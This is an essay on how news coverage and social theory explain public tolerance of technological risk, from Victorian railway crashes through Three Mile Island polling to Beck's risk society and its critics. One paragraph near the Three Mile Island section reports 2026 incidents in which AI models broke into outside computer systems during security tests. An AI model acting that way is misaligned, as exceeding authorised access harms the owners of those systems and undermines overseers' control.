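On 16 July 1884 a locomotive axle broke at Bullhouse in Yorkshire, and most of a passenger train fell down an embankment. Twenty-four people died. According to Greenwood's *The Bullhouse Railway Accident*, newspapers all over the country covered the accident from the next day. The *Sunderland Daily Echo* printed an interview with a passenger who had watched two women die while he lay trapped in the wreckage. Other papers named injured passengers and listed their wounds. Greenwood thinks some of these reports would make a modern tabloid editor hesitate. On the Sunday thousands of people came to look, and some took splinters and bits of glass. Postcards of the wreck were still on sale at least 13 years later.

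The sightseers at Bullhouse seem to have been more curious than outraged, but railways caused many people deep anxiety from the beginning, according to Harrington's *The Neuroses of the Railway*. In 1852 the humorous magazine *Punch* rewrote "Dickory, Dickory, Dock" as a rhyme about a train crash, one of several such jokes in the National Railway Museum's *Punch and Victorian railway poetry*. Survivors sent newspapers their own accounts of crashes, as Wheeler (2022) describes in *The Railway Juggernaut*. Jones-Imhotep argues in *The Dangers of Systems* that by the 1860s people had come to see crashes as a routine product of a large railway system rather than as freak events.

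Charles Francis Adams, a Massachusetts railroad commissioner for ten years, thought that people greatly overrated the danger of rail travel and that newspapers were partly to blame. In *Notes on Railroad Accidents* (1879), he used French records to estimate that stage-coaches had killed or injured about sixty times as many passengers as trains had, relative to the number carried. But a stage-coach accident hurt only a few people and hardly anyone else heard about it, while a railway crash filled the papers with "the largest capitals and the most harrowing details". When an official report made a similar point about the safety of trains, a critic replied in a daily paper with the case of a family of three who had died on their first railway journey.

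Adams reported that rail passengers in Massachusetts made about 303 million journeys from 1871 to 1879, averaging 13 miles each, and that 51 passengers died through no fault of their own. That is about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads in 2024. The comparison is rough, because Adams left out deaths caused by passengers' own carelessness and the road figure includes pedestrians. Still, many people in the 1870s were uneasy about a danger roughly as large as the one American drivers now hardly think about. This is some evidence against the view that the Victorians readily accepted risks that people now refuse.

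Newspaper outrage sometimes had practical results. In August 1871, an express ran into the back of a local train at Revere, near Boston, killing 29 people. At a public meeting two days later, the orator Wendell Phillips called the crash "deliberate murder" by a greedy company. Adams thought this was foolish and unfair to railway staff. But he believed that every new "horror" made travel safer, because public opinion and the courts held the companies to account. He wrote that Revere had led to important changes in how Massachusetts railways ran their trains.

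Bullhouse fits this pattern less well. The government inspector found that the brakes had stopped working once the carriages broke away from the engine, and told the company that this was his second warning in six months. The Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for railways, had no power to require better brakes, and the company started fitting them only after three years and another reminder. Parliament gave the Board that power only in 1889, after the Armagh collision.

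The press of the time was selective too, giving passenger crashes far more attention even though railway workers died in much larger numbers, according to *Digital disasters*, a study of accidents on Britain's railways. The British Newspaper Archive's *Railway Accidents* notes that workers' accidents often appeared in local papers without reaching the national ones. Similar neglect in the United States may help to explain why Congress was so slow to require automatic couplers.

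### Vivid deaths and ordinary ones

Adams had guessed at a mechanism that psychologists tested a century later. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how often various causes of death occur. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, which may have little to do with the news, since anyone unsure of a number tends to guess something in the middle. They also overestimated some causes and underestimated others that were equally common. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested several possible sources of these errors, including how often people came across a cause of death, how well they remembered it and how easily they could imagine it. Warning people about these biases did not help them avoid the errors.

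Earlier work by Slovic and colleagues found that laypeople's estimates of yearly deaths roughly matched technical ones. People can still be badly wrong about a few dangers while putting most of them in about the right order.

In 1979, the psychologists Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared newspaper stories with death statistics. According to a passage quoted in SeenThis' *Charting Death*, diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as murder did, but newspapers ran about three times as many articles about murder as about diseases. The murder articles also tended to be more than twice as long.

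Later researchers have found the same imbalance. Gardiner and Allan's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* describes a study by Calvin Isch of 823,406 American news articles from 1999 to 2020. There was one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and 36 articles for every death from terrorism. Someone who judged danger by counting articles would overrate terrorism relative to heart disease by a factor of more than 11,000. Our World in Data compared deaths in 2023 with coverage by the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs. what we usually die from* (2025) reports that homicide and drug overdoses again received far more than their share of coverage.

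Isch also found that articles about dramatic dangers used more negative emotion and more often discussed new policies, while those about chronic disease mostly discussed what individuals could do. Regular readers could therefore come to expect the government to deal with terrorism but patients to manage their own heart disease, even if they knew roughly how many people each killed.

People's estimates of how many die from each cause tend to follow the amount of news coverage. Coverage may not cause this, because editors choose stories they expect to interest readers. Murder may fill the papers because people were already thinking about it. Coverage also doesn't determine what people will tolerate. CSSLab's *Mortality risks blog*, from Isch's research group, lists traffic accidents among the dangers that get too much coverage for the number of people they kill, yet Americans drive more than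 ever.

The imbalance also seems too old to explain a change in attitudes. Singer and Endreny's *Reporting on Risk* (1994) compared stories about hazards in American newspapers, magazines and television news from 1960 and 1984. In both years, the number of stories about a hazard bore no real relation to the number of deaths it caused, and the hazards that received the most stories in 1960 also tended to receive the most in 1984. A constant bias can help explain why people fear some technologies more than others, but not why they would become less tolerant over time.

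One possible explanation is that the news bias toward unusual events has different effects as technology gets safer. Around 1904, about ten American railway employees died on the job each day, so most of those deaths could hardly have been national news. In 2024 only eight died in the whole year, and any of those deaths could have been. As accidents become rarer, each one may get more attention. People could therefore keep hearing about roughly as many disasters as their grandparents did while the danger fell by a factor of sixty. Television also extended the reach of the news, bringing disasters like the one at Farmington into people's homes.

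### Does any coverage turn people against a technology?

The sociologist Allan Mazur suggested in the early 1980s that the amount of news coverage affects opposition to a technology more than the tone of the coverage does. He thought opposition rises and falls with the number of stories, even if they are balanced, whereas most people who blame the press blame sensational reporting. Gutteling, in *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media*, quotes Mazur's view that media attention "tends to elicit a conservative public bias".

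Even balanced news coverage could plausibly make people less tolerant of a technology. A balanced article about a reactor might quote one expert who says a pipe could burst and another who says it almost certainly won't. A reader who had never thought about the pipe now knows that it might burst. The nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg thought it was much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. Sandman (1994) argued in *Media Coverage of Risk Controversies* that technical information in news stories has little if any effect on the audience, and that most coverage of a risk is about blame, fear and anger instead.

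Gutteling points out that Mazur's evidence was indirect. Mazur measured public reaction by things like the size of demonstrations and the number of threatening letters in a year, and compared these with the amount of coverage. But large demonstrations are themselves news, so a year with more protests would probably have had more stories about the technology even if coverage had no effect on anyone. Demonstrators and people who write threatening letters are also a small and unusual part of the public.

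### From an accident to a new rule

The best-known account of how news affects reactions to risk gives it a smaller part, as one link in a chain of people and organizations passing on information. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) wrote *The Social Amplification of Risk* to explain why some accidents that experts consider minor cause enormous reactions. They took the term "amplification" from communications theory, in which anyone who passes on a message can strengthen parts of it and weaken others.

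News coverage begins with an event, such as a leak, a crash or a scientist's discovery that a chemical is poisonous. Experts and officials then decide what to report. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was considering a pesticide, ethylene dibromide, that had turned up in food and water. The agency knew that leaded petrol also exposed people to the chemical, but it concentrated on food and groundwater because the public was already worried about them. Reporters and politicians therefore heard from the start about the cancer risk from tainted food and water, but not the risk from the air.

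Kasperson and colleagues list four features of news coverage that could increase alarm: its volume, disputes between experts, drama, and images that carry other associations, such as mushroom clouds. Friends, workmates and campaign groups also interpret the news, and people often trust their judgment more than an official's.

People then decide what the event means, and the number of deaths may matter less than what the event suggests about the future. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people understand trains. A small reactor accident can cause great alarm if people take it as a sign that nobody really understands or controls the reactor. Slovic and colleagues interpreted the reaction to Three Mile Island as a response to this kind of warning of trouble to come.

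The reaction to an accident has effects of its own. People stop buying a product, house prices fall near a plant, insurers charge more and legislators tighten the rules. These effects can spread to firms that did nothing wrong. In the 1980s Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but worldwide sales of the cheese, whoever made it, then fell by more than 25 percent. The reaction can also increase the original danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, though starting and stopping are the riskiest parts of running a reactor.

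The same process can make a danger seem smaller. Kasperson and colleagues mentioned radon gas in homes, smoking and driving without a seat belt, which killed many people but caused little alarm in the 1980s. They also rejected the idea that society distorts a "true" risk. An accident that kills few people may do a lot of other damage, and a public reaction can correct experts who counted only deaths.

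This account is useful for describing a controversy afterwards. But if a strong reaction counts as amplification and a weak one as the reverse, no reaction could prove the account wrong. Kasperson and colleagues presented it as a first step and left open whether it would ever predict responses to a new danger. Some of the same researchers later studied 128 hazard events. *Social amplification of risk*, their report on the media and public response, concludes that amplification strongly influenced the social and economic effects but seemed to depend in a regular way on the features of the hazard. The news may therefore have made reactions stronger without determining which hazards people reacted to.

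### Do reporters exaggerate?

Engineers have long complained that the press exaggerates technological risks. Freudenburg, Coleman and colleagues tested this in *Media Coverage of Hazard Events* (1996), using 128 hazard events compiled at another university. They found that only factual matters, such as casualties and damage, had a significant effect on how much coverage an event received. How emotional the subject was made no measurable difference.

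The researchers also compared the original articles and headlines with short factual summaries of the same events. The full stories were generally less emotional than the summaries, even when the event involved nuclear or toxic hazards. Their main explanation was that reporters quote officials, who tend to set the tone and give the impression that someone responsible is handling the problem. In *Media underplay technology hazards*, Freudenburg went further and suggested that reporters may be "underplaying the dangers inherent to a technological world".

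The comparison with summaries doesn't fully support this. A summary of a chemical leak may do little more than list the dead, the injured and the poisons involved, so an ordinary article could be calmer than the summary and still alarm readers. But Sandman thought alarming statements generally outnumber reassuring ones in news about risk, except perhaps in a crisis, when reporters seem to hold back for fear of causing panic.

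Freudenburg and colleagues found that coverage depended on casualties, while Combs and Slovic found that it bore little relation to deaths. Both can be right if coverage is proportional to deaths within one kind of hazard but not across different kinds. If newspapers print one story for every two people who die in plane crashes and one for every thousand who die of heart disease, a crash that kills 200 people will get ten times as many stories as one that kills 20. But flying will still get 500 times as much coverage per death as heart disease. Singer and Endreny found a similar pattern in American news. Accidents that killed five or more people at once ranked at or near the top for attention, although, apart from car crashes, such accidents killed few people in a year.

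Singer and Endreny also compared stories from 1960 and 1984 and found no sign that the media had become more averse to risk. Stories in 1984 gave more attention to the benefits of hazardous activities than stories in 1960 did. The change was small, and the stories from the two years may have covered different hazards. But the National Research Council committee dated the growth of conflict over technology to about the same years, so a more hostile press is unlikely to have caused it.

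Nuclear power was an exception. In 1960 most stories about it stressed its benefits, and by 1984 most stressed its costs. Singer and Endreny thought that the media seldom start such changes and mostly follow other people. For instance, stories about the space shuttle in 1984 did not mention its dangers, and this changed only after *Challenger* exploded in 1986.

### What Three Mile Island did to public opinion

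The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 is a good test of whether news coverage makes people less tolerant, because almost every American heard about it and pollsters had already been asking about nuclear power. Reporters covered it heavily for several days, and the coverage included a warning that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode. The accident did no apparent harm to anyone's health, so people were reacting almost entirely to the news.

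An article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, reviews more than forty polls from April 1979 to January 1980. The polling firm Harris repeatedly asked a national sample whether they favoured building more nuclear power plants in the United States.

| When Harris asked | Lead of supporters over opponents (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 |
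| Shortly after it | 1 |
| August 1979 | 19 |
| October and November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 |

A shrinking lead can exaggerate how many people switched sides, because each person who moves from support to opposition leaves one fewer supporter and adds one more opponent. The lead would fall from 26 points to 1 if only about one American in eight switched. By January 1980 the lead was 14 points smaller than before the accident, a net rise of about 7 percentage points in opposition.

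Weinberg's remark about unscaring people fits these figures poorly, because most of the lost support came back within five months, as the accident dropped out of the headlines. Mazur's hypothesis fits them better, since support fell when coverage was heavy, recovered when it faded and fell again in late October, when a presidential commission published its report. But the report also contained new information about what had gone wrong, so people who changed their minds then may have been responding to the findings rather than to the number of stories.

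Opinions about the safety of nuclear plants hardly changed between a Harris poll in October 1978 and another in the week after the Three Mile Island accident.

| Answer (%) | October 1978 | April 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Very safe | 26 | 21 |
| Somewhat safe | 38 | 46 |
| Not so safe | 28 | 30 |
| No answer | 8 | 3 |

The share of people who thought reactors "not so safe" rose by 2 points, which could easily be chance, while supporters' lead over opponents fell by 25 points. Some people who had thought plants very safe presumably moved to "somewhat safe", an answer vague enough to suit nearly anyone with doubts. But many people also seem to have become less willing to build reactors even though they had not decided that reactors were unsafe. This may be a rare case in which news of an accident reduced risk tolerance itself, at least for a while.

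Other polls suggest a more ordinary reason for the drop, that people wanted to wait and see. Between 67 and 75 percent approved of a temporary halt to new plants until questions about safety were answered. Only 21 to 26 percent objected to licensing more plants if the government insisted on better safety standards. Pollsters could move opposition by 40 points by changing how much assurance of safety a question offered, far more than the accident did.

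People were frightened at first. In one poll, 12 percent of Americans, and 22 percent of those in the East, said they were extremely worried about their own or their family's safety. In three early polls, between half and three-quarters of respondents rejected the idea that it was a freak accident. But no pollster repeated the questions about how serious the accident was, so nobody knows how long the fear lasted. Many people were also sceptical of what they read. In the Rocky Mountain states, 40 percent thought the coverage had been mainly opinionated and emotional, while 38 percent thought it had been factual.

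### Opposition came before the accident

Many Americans already opposed living near a reactor before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. In October 1978, Harris found 56 percent opposed to a nuclear plant in their community and 35 percent in favour, a sharp reversal of its earlier results. Shortly after the accident, CBS News and the *New York Times* repeated the question and found nearly the same split. This is strong evidence that news of the accident did not create local opposition. The news probably added to it later, because the poll series that Rankin and colleagues described shows another large rise in opposition by 1980.

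Support for building more plants anywhere had also started to fall in the months before the accident. *Resources* suggests that the accident had so little lasting effect on public opinion partly because many of the people most likely to turn against reactors had already done so. Another reason is that people could interpret the accident in different ways. Supporters could point out that the emergency systems had worked and nobody was hurt, while opponents could say that only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

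If opposition came first, some of the link between coverage and opposition must exist because opposition leads to coverage. By 1979 opponents of nuclear power had been suing over reactors for most of the decade, so reporters who arrived at Three Mile Island found an established dispute and many critics to interview. The same leak might have received much less coverage in 1960, when most stories about nuclear power concerned its benefits. Kasperson and colleagues describe the media as a battlefield on which the two sides of a controversy compete, which requires both sides to exist already.

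News coverage and conflict can also increase each other. Reporters cover an accident, their stories draw new members to campaign groups, and the groups' protests and lawsuits give reporters more to write about. To measure each effect separately, a researcher would need frequent counts of stories and frequent polls with the same wording, both starting well before the accident. The polls from 1979 were too far apart for this.

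The accident had a longer effect through government than through public opinion, because opinion may recover within months but a rule stays in force until someone changes it. Four years after the accident, Suffolk County was able to use the emergency-planning rule that followed it against the Shoreham plant.

Later nuclear accidents also had mixed effects. Gallup recorded its highest opposition to local plants just after Chernobyl, but it had not asked the question for seven years, so some of the rise may have come before the explosion. National support was almost unchanged a year after Fukushima.

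The AI incidents of 2026 offer another possible test. Between late July and September, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests, and other AI companies reported similar cases. News of the incidents may well have added to the fear of AI hacking in the October poll reported by ABC News, but one poll can't show that, and concern about AI had been growing for years. The Annenberg Public Policy Center measured a rise in opposition to local data centers, but that rise came before Anthropic's first disclosure. To detect an effect of the incidents, a pollster would need to have asked the same question about hacking in June and again in the autumn.

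## Has technology itself created a new kind of risk?

News coverage can strengthen the reaction to an accident, but it doesn't explain why reactors worried people more than trains did. One possible reason is that a reactor is a new kind of danger. Wildavsky thought it unlikely that danger had risen in many fields at once, so he concluded that people had changed. Beck argued in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the first chapter of *Risk Society* (1986), that people were responding to a change in the dangers themselves.

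### From sharing wealth to sharing harm

Beck began with poor societies, where he said people mostly fight over who gets food, wages and housing. They put up with smoke and injuries because they see factories as a way out of hunger. By the 1970s the welfare states of Western Europe had largely met these needs, and for many people being overweight had become a bigger problem than going hungry. Side effects that had once seemed acceptable no longer did. This part of the argument has the same weakness as the economists' view, since wealth alone can't explain why people respond so differently to different technologies.

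Beck's more original claim was that industry had begun to produce dangers of a different kind. A nineteenth-century factory accident injured people on the spot, everyone could see what had happened, and an insurer could pay. Radioactivity and many poisons can cross borders, harm people who are not yet born and go undetected without scientific instruments. Nuclear plants, he wrote, were "not privately insured or insurable". People living near Three Mile Island could not tell for themselves whether the accident had hurt them, so they had to rely on experts, who made mistakes and disagreed.

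These dangers also spread differently from wealth. Beck's slogan was "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". A rich family can move away from a chemical works and buy better food, but it breathes the same air as everyone else and drinks from the same water main. Rich countries exported pesticides to poor ones, and the pesticides came back in fruit, cacao beans and tea. Beck expected shared danger to unite people who had little else in common, and he saw this in the citizens' groups opposing nuclear power and toxic waste. In his view, West Germany had begun to move from conflicts over wealth to conflicts over harm by the early 1970s at the latest, though it was not yet fully a risk society.

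The slogan is too strong, as Beck partly admitted. He also wrote that wealth collects at the top of society and risk at the bottom, and that dangerous industries are drawn to poor countries. One of his examples was Bhopal in India, where gas from a pesticide factory killed about 3,000 people within a week in December 1984. A German paper, *Not ist hierarchisch, Smog ist demokratisch*, contrasts his slogan with research on environmental justice, according to which pollution affects rich and poor unequally.

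Beck was more convincing about why people stop believing experts. In 1985 a council of West German experts reported that the population's exposure to lead was "not dangerous on average". Beck replied that if two men have two apples and one man eats both, they have eaten one each on average. In its next sentence, the council said that children living near certain factories sometimes had dangerous concentrations of lead. A parent near one of those factories would have good reason to distrust later assurances based on averages. An argument about a pollution limit can therefore be about who will bear the harm, even if both sides talk only about chemistry.

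Beck also wrote that even a very unlikely accident is too likely if a single one means annihilation. That argument applies to nuclear war but not to reactor accidents. Chernobyl, the worst reactor accident so far, may eventually kill several thousand people through cancer, according to United Nations estimates, though other estimates are much higher. The poison gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands almost at once, and people could feel the gas burning their eyes.

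Critics told Beck that worries about technological risk were a luxury of people who live in unusual safety. In *Living in the world risk society*, a lecture at the London School of Economics, Beck (2006) replied that it doesn't matter whether the world is objectively safer, because a risk is a catastrophe that people expect, and they act on the expectation. This reply weakens his 1986 theory, which explained public unease mainly by a change in the dangers themselves. If unease can grow while the world gets safer, something else must be making people expect catastrophe.

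Beck's lecture suggests one cause. Governments and companies promise complete safety, so people experience each accident as a broken promise. Beck mentioned ministers who jumped into rivers or got their children to eat hamburgers to show there was no danger. After a few such promises fail, people come to see science, business and government as possible sources of danger as well as protectors.

Beck also thought that learning by trial and error had stopped working in many fields, because society can't permit just a little nuclear energy or a little genetically modified food. This is almost the opposite of Wildavsky's complaint that people now demand guarantees before any trial. Beck's examples are poor, since governments did start with a few small reactors, and engineers learned much from Three Mile Island. But he was right about some technologies. CFCs, a family of coolants, had been known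 for about 45 years when chemists first proposed, in 1974, that they were destroying the ozone layer. By then the gases were in refrigerators all over the world, so the trial had already taken place on a global scale.

### Risks that somebody chose

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens distinguished external risk, such as a flood or a bad harvest, from manufactured risk, which comes from human knowledge and technology. People often have no past experience to help them judge manufactured risk. An insurer can predict next year's road deaths quite well from last year's, but there is no earlier case of burning this much coal from which to predict the effects on the climate.

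According to Itzen and Müller, Giddens also thought that modern societies believe they can decide their own future, while traditional ones left it to religion, custom or nature. People who see the future as a matter of choice are more likely to ask who is responsible for its dangers.

He also described a trap for officials. If they warn the public early and the danger turns out to be small, they look like scaremongers, but if they wait for proof, they seem to be covering the danger up. Even a successful warning may seem unnecessary afterwards, because people avoided the danger. Careful officials can therefore still lose the public's trust over manufactured risks, where the evidence tends to arrive late.

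The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann instead defined a risk as a possible harm that people trace to a decision, and a danger as one they think comes from outside. His example was the umbrella. Before umbrellas existed, getting wet was bad luck. Now either choice carries a risk, because people may get wet if they leave home without an umbrella or leave it somewhere if they take one.

Luhmann's distinction helps explain protest because the same hazard can be a risk to one person and a danger to another. A power company decides to build a reactor and weighs the chance of an accident against its profits. The family next door had no part in that decision, so the reactor is as much an outside threat to them as a flood would be. This may partly explain Starr's finding that people accept more danger from things they choose.

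It also suggests how complaints could increase while deaths fall. Suppose floods kill 100 people in a valley every ten years, and their families blame the weather. The government then builds dikes, and floods kill only ten people every ten years, but now their families can blame whoever decided how high to build the dikes. Itzen describes something similar on German roads in winter, where the law helped to turn icy weather into a matter of public responsibility. The law responded to what people had come to expect of the state, and then strengthened those expectations.

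If Luhmann was right, refusing a technology is also a decision that harms people. People who delay self-driving cars until they are nearly perfect are choosing to allow some crash deaths that the cars would have prevented. But nobody can tell which victims would have lived, so the families have no one to protest against. It is therefore much easier to blame a company for the harm its product does than an official for the harm done by blocking one.

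Giddens's and Luhmann's theories both allow for considerable protest before the 1970s. Luhmann thought that people began to trace harm to human decisions, and so to argue about risk, around the mid-eighteenth century. Bernoulli and d'Alembert were debating smallpox inoculation at that time, so his date fits the historians' evidence much better than Beck's.

### How new were the dangers?

Fressoz looked in nineteenth-century France for the features of modern risk that Beck considered new. He found people worrying about nearly all of them, and he complained that sociologists had made past risks look tame to make present ones look new. But people can worry about a danger that doesn't exist, or fail to notice one that does. Judging whether a feature is new therefore requires checking both whether people feared it earlier and whether the technology of the time could cause it.

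Beck has the better case on scale. CFCs thinned the ozone layer that protects everyone on earth, and no single nineteenth-century factory could do that. Fressoz's best counter-example is the Paris gasholder of 1823, which one opponent warned could kill 600,000 citizens in a single malfunction. Coal gas releases roughly 20 megajoules per cubic metre when it burns, so the 5,700 cubic metres inside held about as much energy as 27 tonnes of TNT, and an explosion would have released only part of it as blast. That could have wrecked the neighbourhood, as the Academy of Sciences expected if the gas exploded, but it could not have destroyed the city.

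Nuclear waste is the obvious example in Beck's favour on duration, since half of any plutonium-239 in it will remain after 24,000 years. Critics of vaccination also worried about later generations. Chambon de Montaux, a doctor and former mayor of Paris, told the Academy of Sciences in 1821 that the question concerned the safety of "our descendents" as well as the living. In 1849 Hector Carnot claimed that vaccination had merely moved deaths from childhood to adult life. By his figures, a Parisian man of 20 could expect to live another 37 years at the end of the eighteenth century but only 26 in 1844. A statistician later showed that Carnot had probably misused the mortality tables.

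Coal is a stronger counter-example than vaccination. Some of the carbon dioxide from the steam engines of the 1850s is still in the air, warming the planet. So the nineteenth century did have a danger that was global and would last for centuries. Hardly anyone at the time understood this, although Huzar guessed at it.

Whether insurers can cover a danger depends partly on how often losses occur and how large each one is. Suppose 1,000 factories each have a 1 in 100 chance every year of a $1 million fire. An insurer can expect about ten fires a year and pay for them by charging each factory a little over $10,000. Now suppose a country's reactors together have a 1 in 10,000 chance every year of a $500 billion accident. The average cost is only $50 million a year, but an insurer that saved this amount every year for a century would have $5 billion, a hundredth of the cost of one accident.

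In 1957, private insurers in the United States would cover a reactor for only $60 million, so Congress promised up to $500 million more and capped the industry's liability at the total. Beck's claim that nobody would insure a reactor privately is therefore true only of insurance against the worst case.

In the nineteenth century, too, many victims of industry received nothing. The Paris gasholder's opponents had complained that nobody would insure it. In May 1842 a locomotive's axle broke on the line from Paris to Versailles, and dozens of passengers died. At the trial, the experts contradicted one another so much that the court could not establish guilt, and the victims got no compensation. The company's defenders compared the passengers to the soldiers of Napoleon's victory at Austerlitz.

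In *The Lessons of Disasters*, an essay prompted by Fukushima, Fressoz (2011) points out that Beck based his picture of an insured industrial society on a book by the French scholar François Ewald about insurance for accidents at work. Beck treated the book as if it covered every danger of the period. Germany introduced this insurance only in 1884, and by the late 1950s nuclear reactors had already shown that private insurance had limits. Industrial societies could therefore insure most of their accidents for about 70 years, which Beck took to be the whole of industrial history before his own time.

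Beck thought older hazards "assaulted the nose or the eyes", while modern ones escape the senses. The pesticide residues that scientists found in mothers' milk in the 1980s support him, since no mother could have noticed them. But officials in Paris already worried about invisible poisons in 1833. That year, a year after a cholera epidemic, the contractor who ran the city's sewage dump drilled a well about 70 metres deep and poured in 200 cubic metres of foul liquid on the first day. The Prefect of Police closed the well at once, for fear of contaminating the water under Paris. His experts told him that underground currents would carry the filth far away, though they had little evidence.

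In the early 1860s the French writer François-Vincent Raspail warned that industry was poisoning the public with doses of arsenic, lead and mercury too small for official chemists to find. He told his readers to test different diets on their own bodies and to organize networks of shopkeepers they could trust. The danger was partly real, but his method was nearly useless for finding it. Chemists can now measure traces that Raspail could only suspect, so reliable knowledge of hidden poisons is mostly recent, even though awareness of them is old.

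These examples can be put together to see which hazards have all four features.

| Hazard | Harms people far beyond the country of origin | Harms later generations | Worst case exceeds what private insurers will cover | Victims can't perceive it directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor accident | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carbon dioxide from coal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Syphilis from early vaccination | No | Yes | No | Yes |
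| Paris gasholder explosion | No | No | Yes | No |
| Car crash | No | No | No | No |

The new kind of risk Beck described does exist, but one of its clearest examples dates back to the steam engine. The table also shows why his argument is compatible with falling death rates. Car crashes kill far more Americans than reactors do and have none of the four features, so a society could make its roads and factories much safer while its global, long-lasting dangers grew.

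The four features may help explain which technologies people reject, since they resemble the dread and unknown risk that Slovic and colleagues measured. They are less useful for explaining when people reject a technology. American opposition to local reactors has fallen since the 1980s, although reactors still have all four features. Beck anticipated one possible reason in 1986, when he wrote that people could defend one hazardous product by dramatizing the dangers of another, and that alarm about the climate would make nuclear power look less risky.

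### Why the 1970s looked like a beginning

Boudia and Jas (2007), in *Risk and "Risk Society" in Historical Perspective*, argue that sociologists exaggerated the break around 1970. Countries had been passing more and more laws on food, medicines and industrial pollution since about 1870. Scandals over drugs and pesticides brought new rules between the world wars, and a large network of international bodies grew up after 1945. Boudia and Jas accept that nuclear weapons and accidents exposed the limits of insurance, but they date this to the 1950s. On this view, the changes came at different times, and the 1970s were one busy period among others.

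Sociologists writing around 2000 tended to put the start of the risk society about thirty years earlier, which is roughly as far back as an adult can remember. Anything before that can easily seem like a single quiet age. People also forget crises quickly, so a scandal may seem new even if a similar one happened only twenty years before. These limits of memory plausibly help explain why the change seemed sudden, but they can't be the whole explanation. Beck dated the change in West Germany to less than twenty years before he wrote, and he had lived through it as an adult.

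Politics probably influenced the theory as well. In the 1980s trade unions were losing power in Britain, the Reagan administration was bringing the Environmental Protection Agency closer to industry, and the West German government was ignoring the demands of environmental groups. Boudia and Jas read *Risk Society* partly as a proposal for a new kind of politics to replace the old one. The book appeared just as the cloud from Chernobyl was spreading over Europe.

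In 2011 Fressoz objected that Beck's theory is itself a story of progress, in which a generation finally sees the dangers of science after a blind past. After Fukushima, Beck told *Le Monde* that the myth of progress and security was heading for collapse. Fressoz replied that China and India had just confirmed plans for fifty reactors, and that Japan had built dozens in an earthquake zone despite free elections, an independent press and an organized green movement. American support for nuclear power has risen since 2016, which also counts against Beck's prediction. But Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, which supports it. Beck had sat on the commission that advised the German government after Fukushima.

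Beck could concede much without abandoning his theory. He had already written in 1986 that such risks were as old as industry and that people had merely failed to notice them while escaping poverty. Fressoz's cases disprove the claim that people failed to notice. In *World at Risk*, Beck later described modern history as combining continuity and rupture, with the same principles but changed basic institutions. That is close to Barthe's answer to Fressoz, that society now reflects on its dangers more than it did.

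This leaves a narrower claim, that insurers, courts and national governments can no longer cope with some of the dangers industry creates. The claim is true of carbon dioxide, which no country can control alone, and of nuclear waste, but it describes most everyday hazards poorly. National rules and safer machines have greatly reduced deaths in cars, mines and factories, and continued to do so after the 1970s.

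### What changed in the twentieth century

Itzen and Müller agree with the historians who reject Beck's date, but think that risks increased drastically in number and kind during the twentieth century, as did the means of dealing with them. For example, Beck reported that West German farmers used 143 kilograms of artificial fertilizer per hectare in 1951 and 378 in 1983. Grain yields doubled over the same period, so the extra chemicals also brought a large benefit.

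The studies that Itzen and Müller collected suggest that responsibility changed at least as much as danger did. Road deaths rose steeply in West Germany in the 1950s, as people bought cars. Kai Nowak found that safety experts increasingly responded by teaching drivers to control themselves. That made individuals responsible for safety, while the law on winter roads moved some of the responsibility to the authorities. Meike Haunschild describes a debate from the same decade in which some politicians feared that a larger welfare state would be a risk, because it would have too much power over citizens. People were arguing about how much protection they wanted well before the 1970s.

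Sebastian Haus's study of AIDS among West German gay men in the 1980s comes closer to Beck. Doctors did not yet fully understand the disease, and politicians and newspapers blamed gay sex for the epidemic. The men had to decide what to do before experts agreed on what was safe. Haus treats this as typical of a late-twentieth-century crisis of knowledge, in which the main problem was not knowing how large the risk was. HIV is not a technology, though, so better explanations of this kind of uncertainty need not involve machines.

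Nicolai Hannig found that experts were becoming more tolerant of some risks at about the time when, according to Wildavsky, people were demanding a world without any. In the nineteenth century, Swiss and German authorities tried to block natural hazards such as floods altogether. During the twentieth, planners came to accept that they could not prevent every disaster in a complex society, and that trying to do so often had unintended effects.

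Beck's favourite example of a danger that crossed borders was the effect of air pollution on forests. He expected it to kill the woods of Germany and Scandinavia, but most of the trees survived, partly because power stations cut their sulphur emissions and partly because scientists had overestimated the damage. The alarm was exaggerated but useful, and it supported Beck's claim that a risk could change politics whether or not the science behind it held up.

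The clearest West German evidence for Beck is the protest at Wyhl, a village near the French border. In February 1975, winegrowers, students and other local people occupied the site of a planned reactor. Police removed them, but a few days later a crowd of more than 20,000 came back. A court soon stopped construction, and the company never built the plant. This was the alliance across classes that Beck described. But many of the winegrowers feared not only radiation but also that steam from the cooling towers would keep the sun off their vines, much as farmers near Marseille had complained about fumes on their olive trees. The prefect had jailed those farmers' leaders, whereas at Wyhl the government hesitated to use force for long and the court halted the project while it considered the protesters' case.

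Rich countries also avoided danger by moving it abroad. Fressoz thinks that they never became wary of technology and simply shifted its worst effects elsewhere. He overstates the case, because roads, construction sites and reactors can't move, and the danger per mile or per worker has fallen at home as well. But his point is an important qualification. In 2013 a building full of clothing workshops collapsed in Bangladesh and killed more than 1,100 workers, many of whom had been making clothes for European companies. Few of the customers would have allowed such a building in their own town, and most had never heard of it.

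## Have changes in culture and trust made people less tolerant?

Every society worries about some dangers and ignores others, and the ones it worries about are often not the deadliest. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), Mary Douglas, a British anthropologist, and Aaron Wildavsky tried to explain how a society chooses which dangers to worry about. They attributed modern alarm to the groups that raised it and to what those groups needed to survive, whereas Beck attributed it mainly to a change in the dangers.

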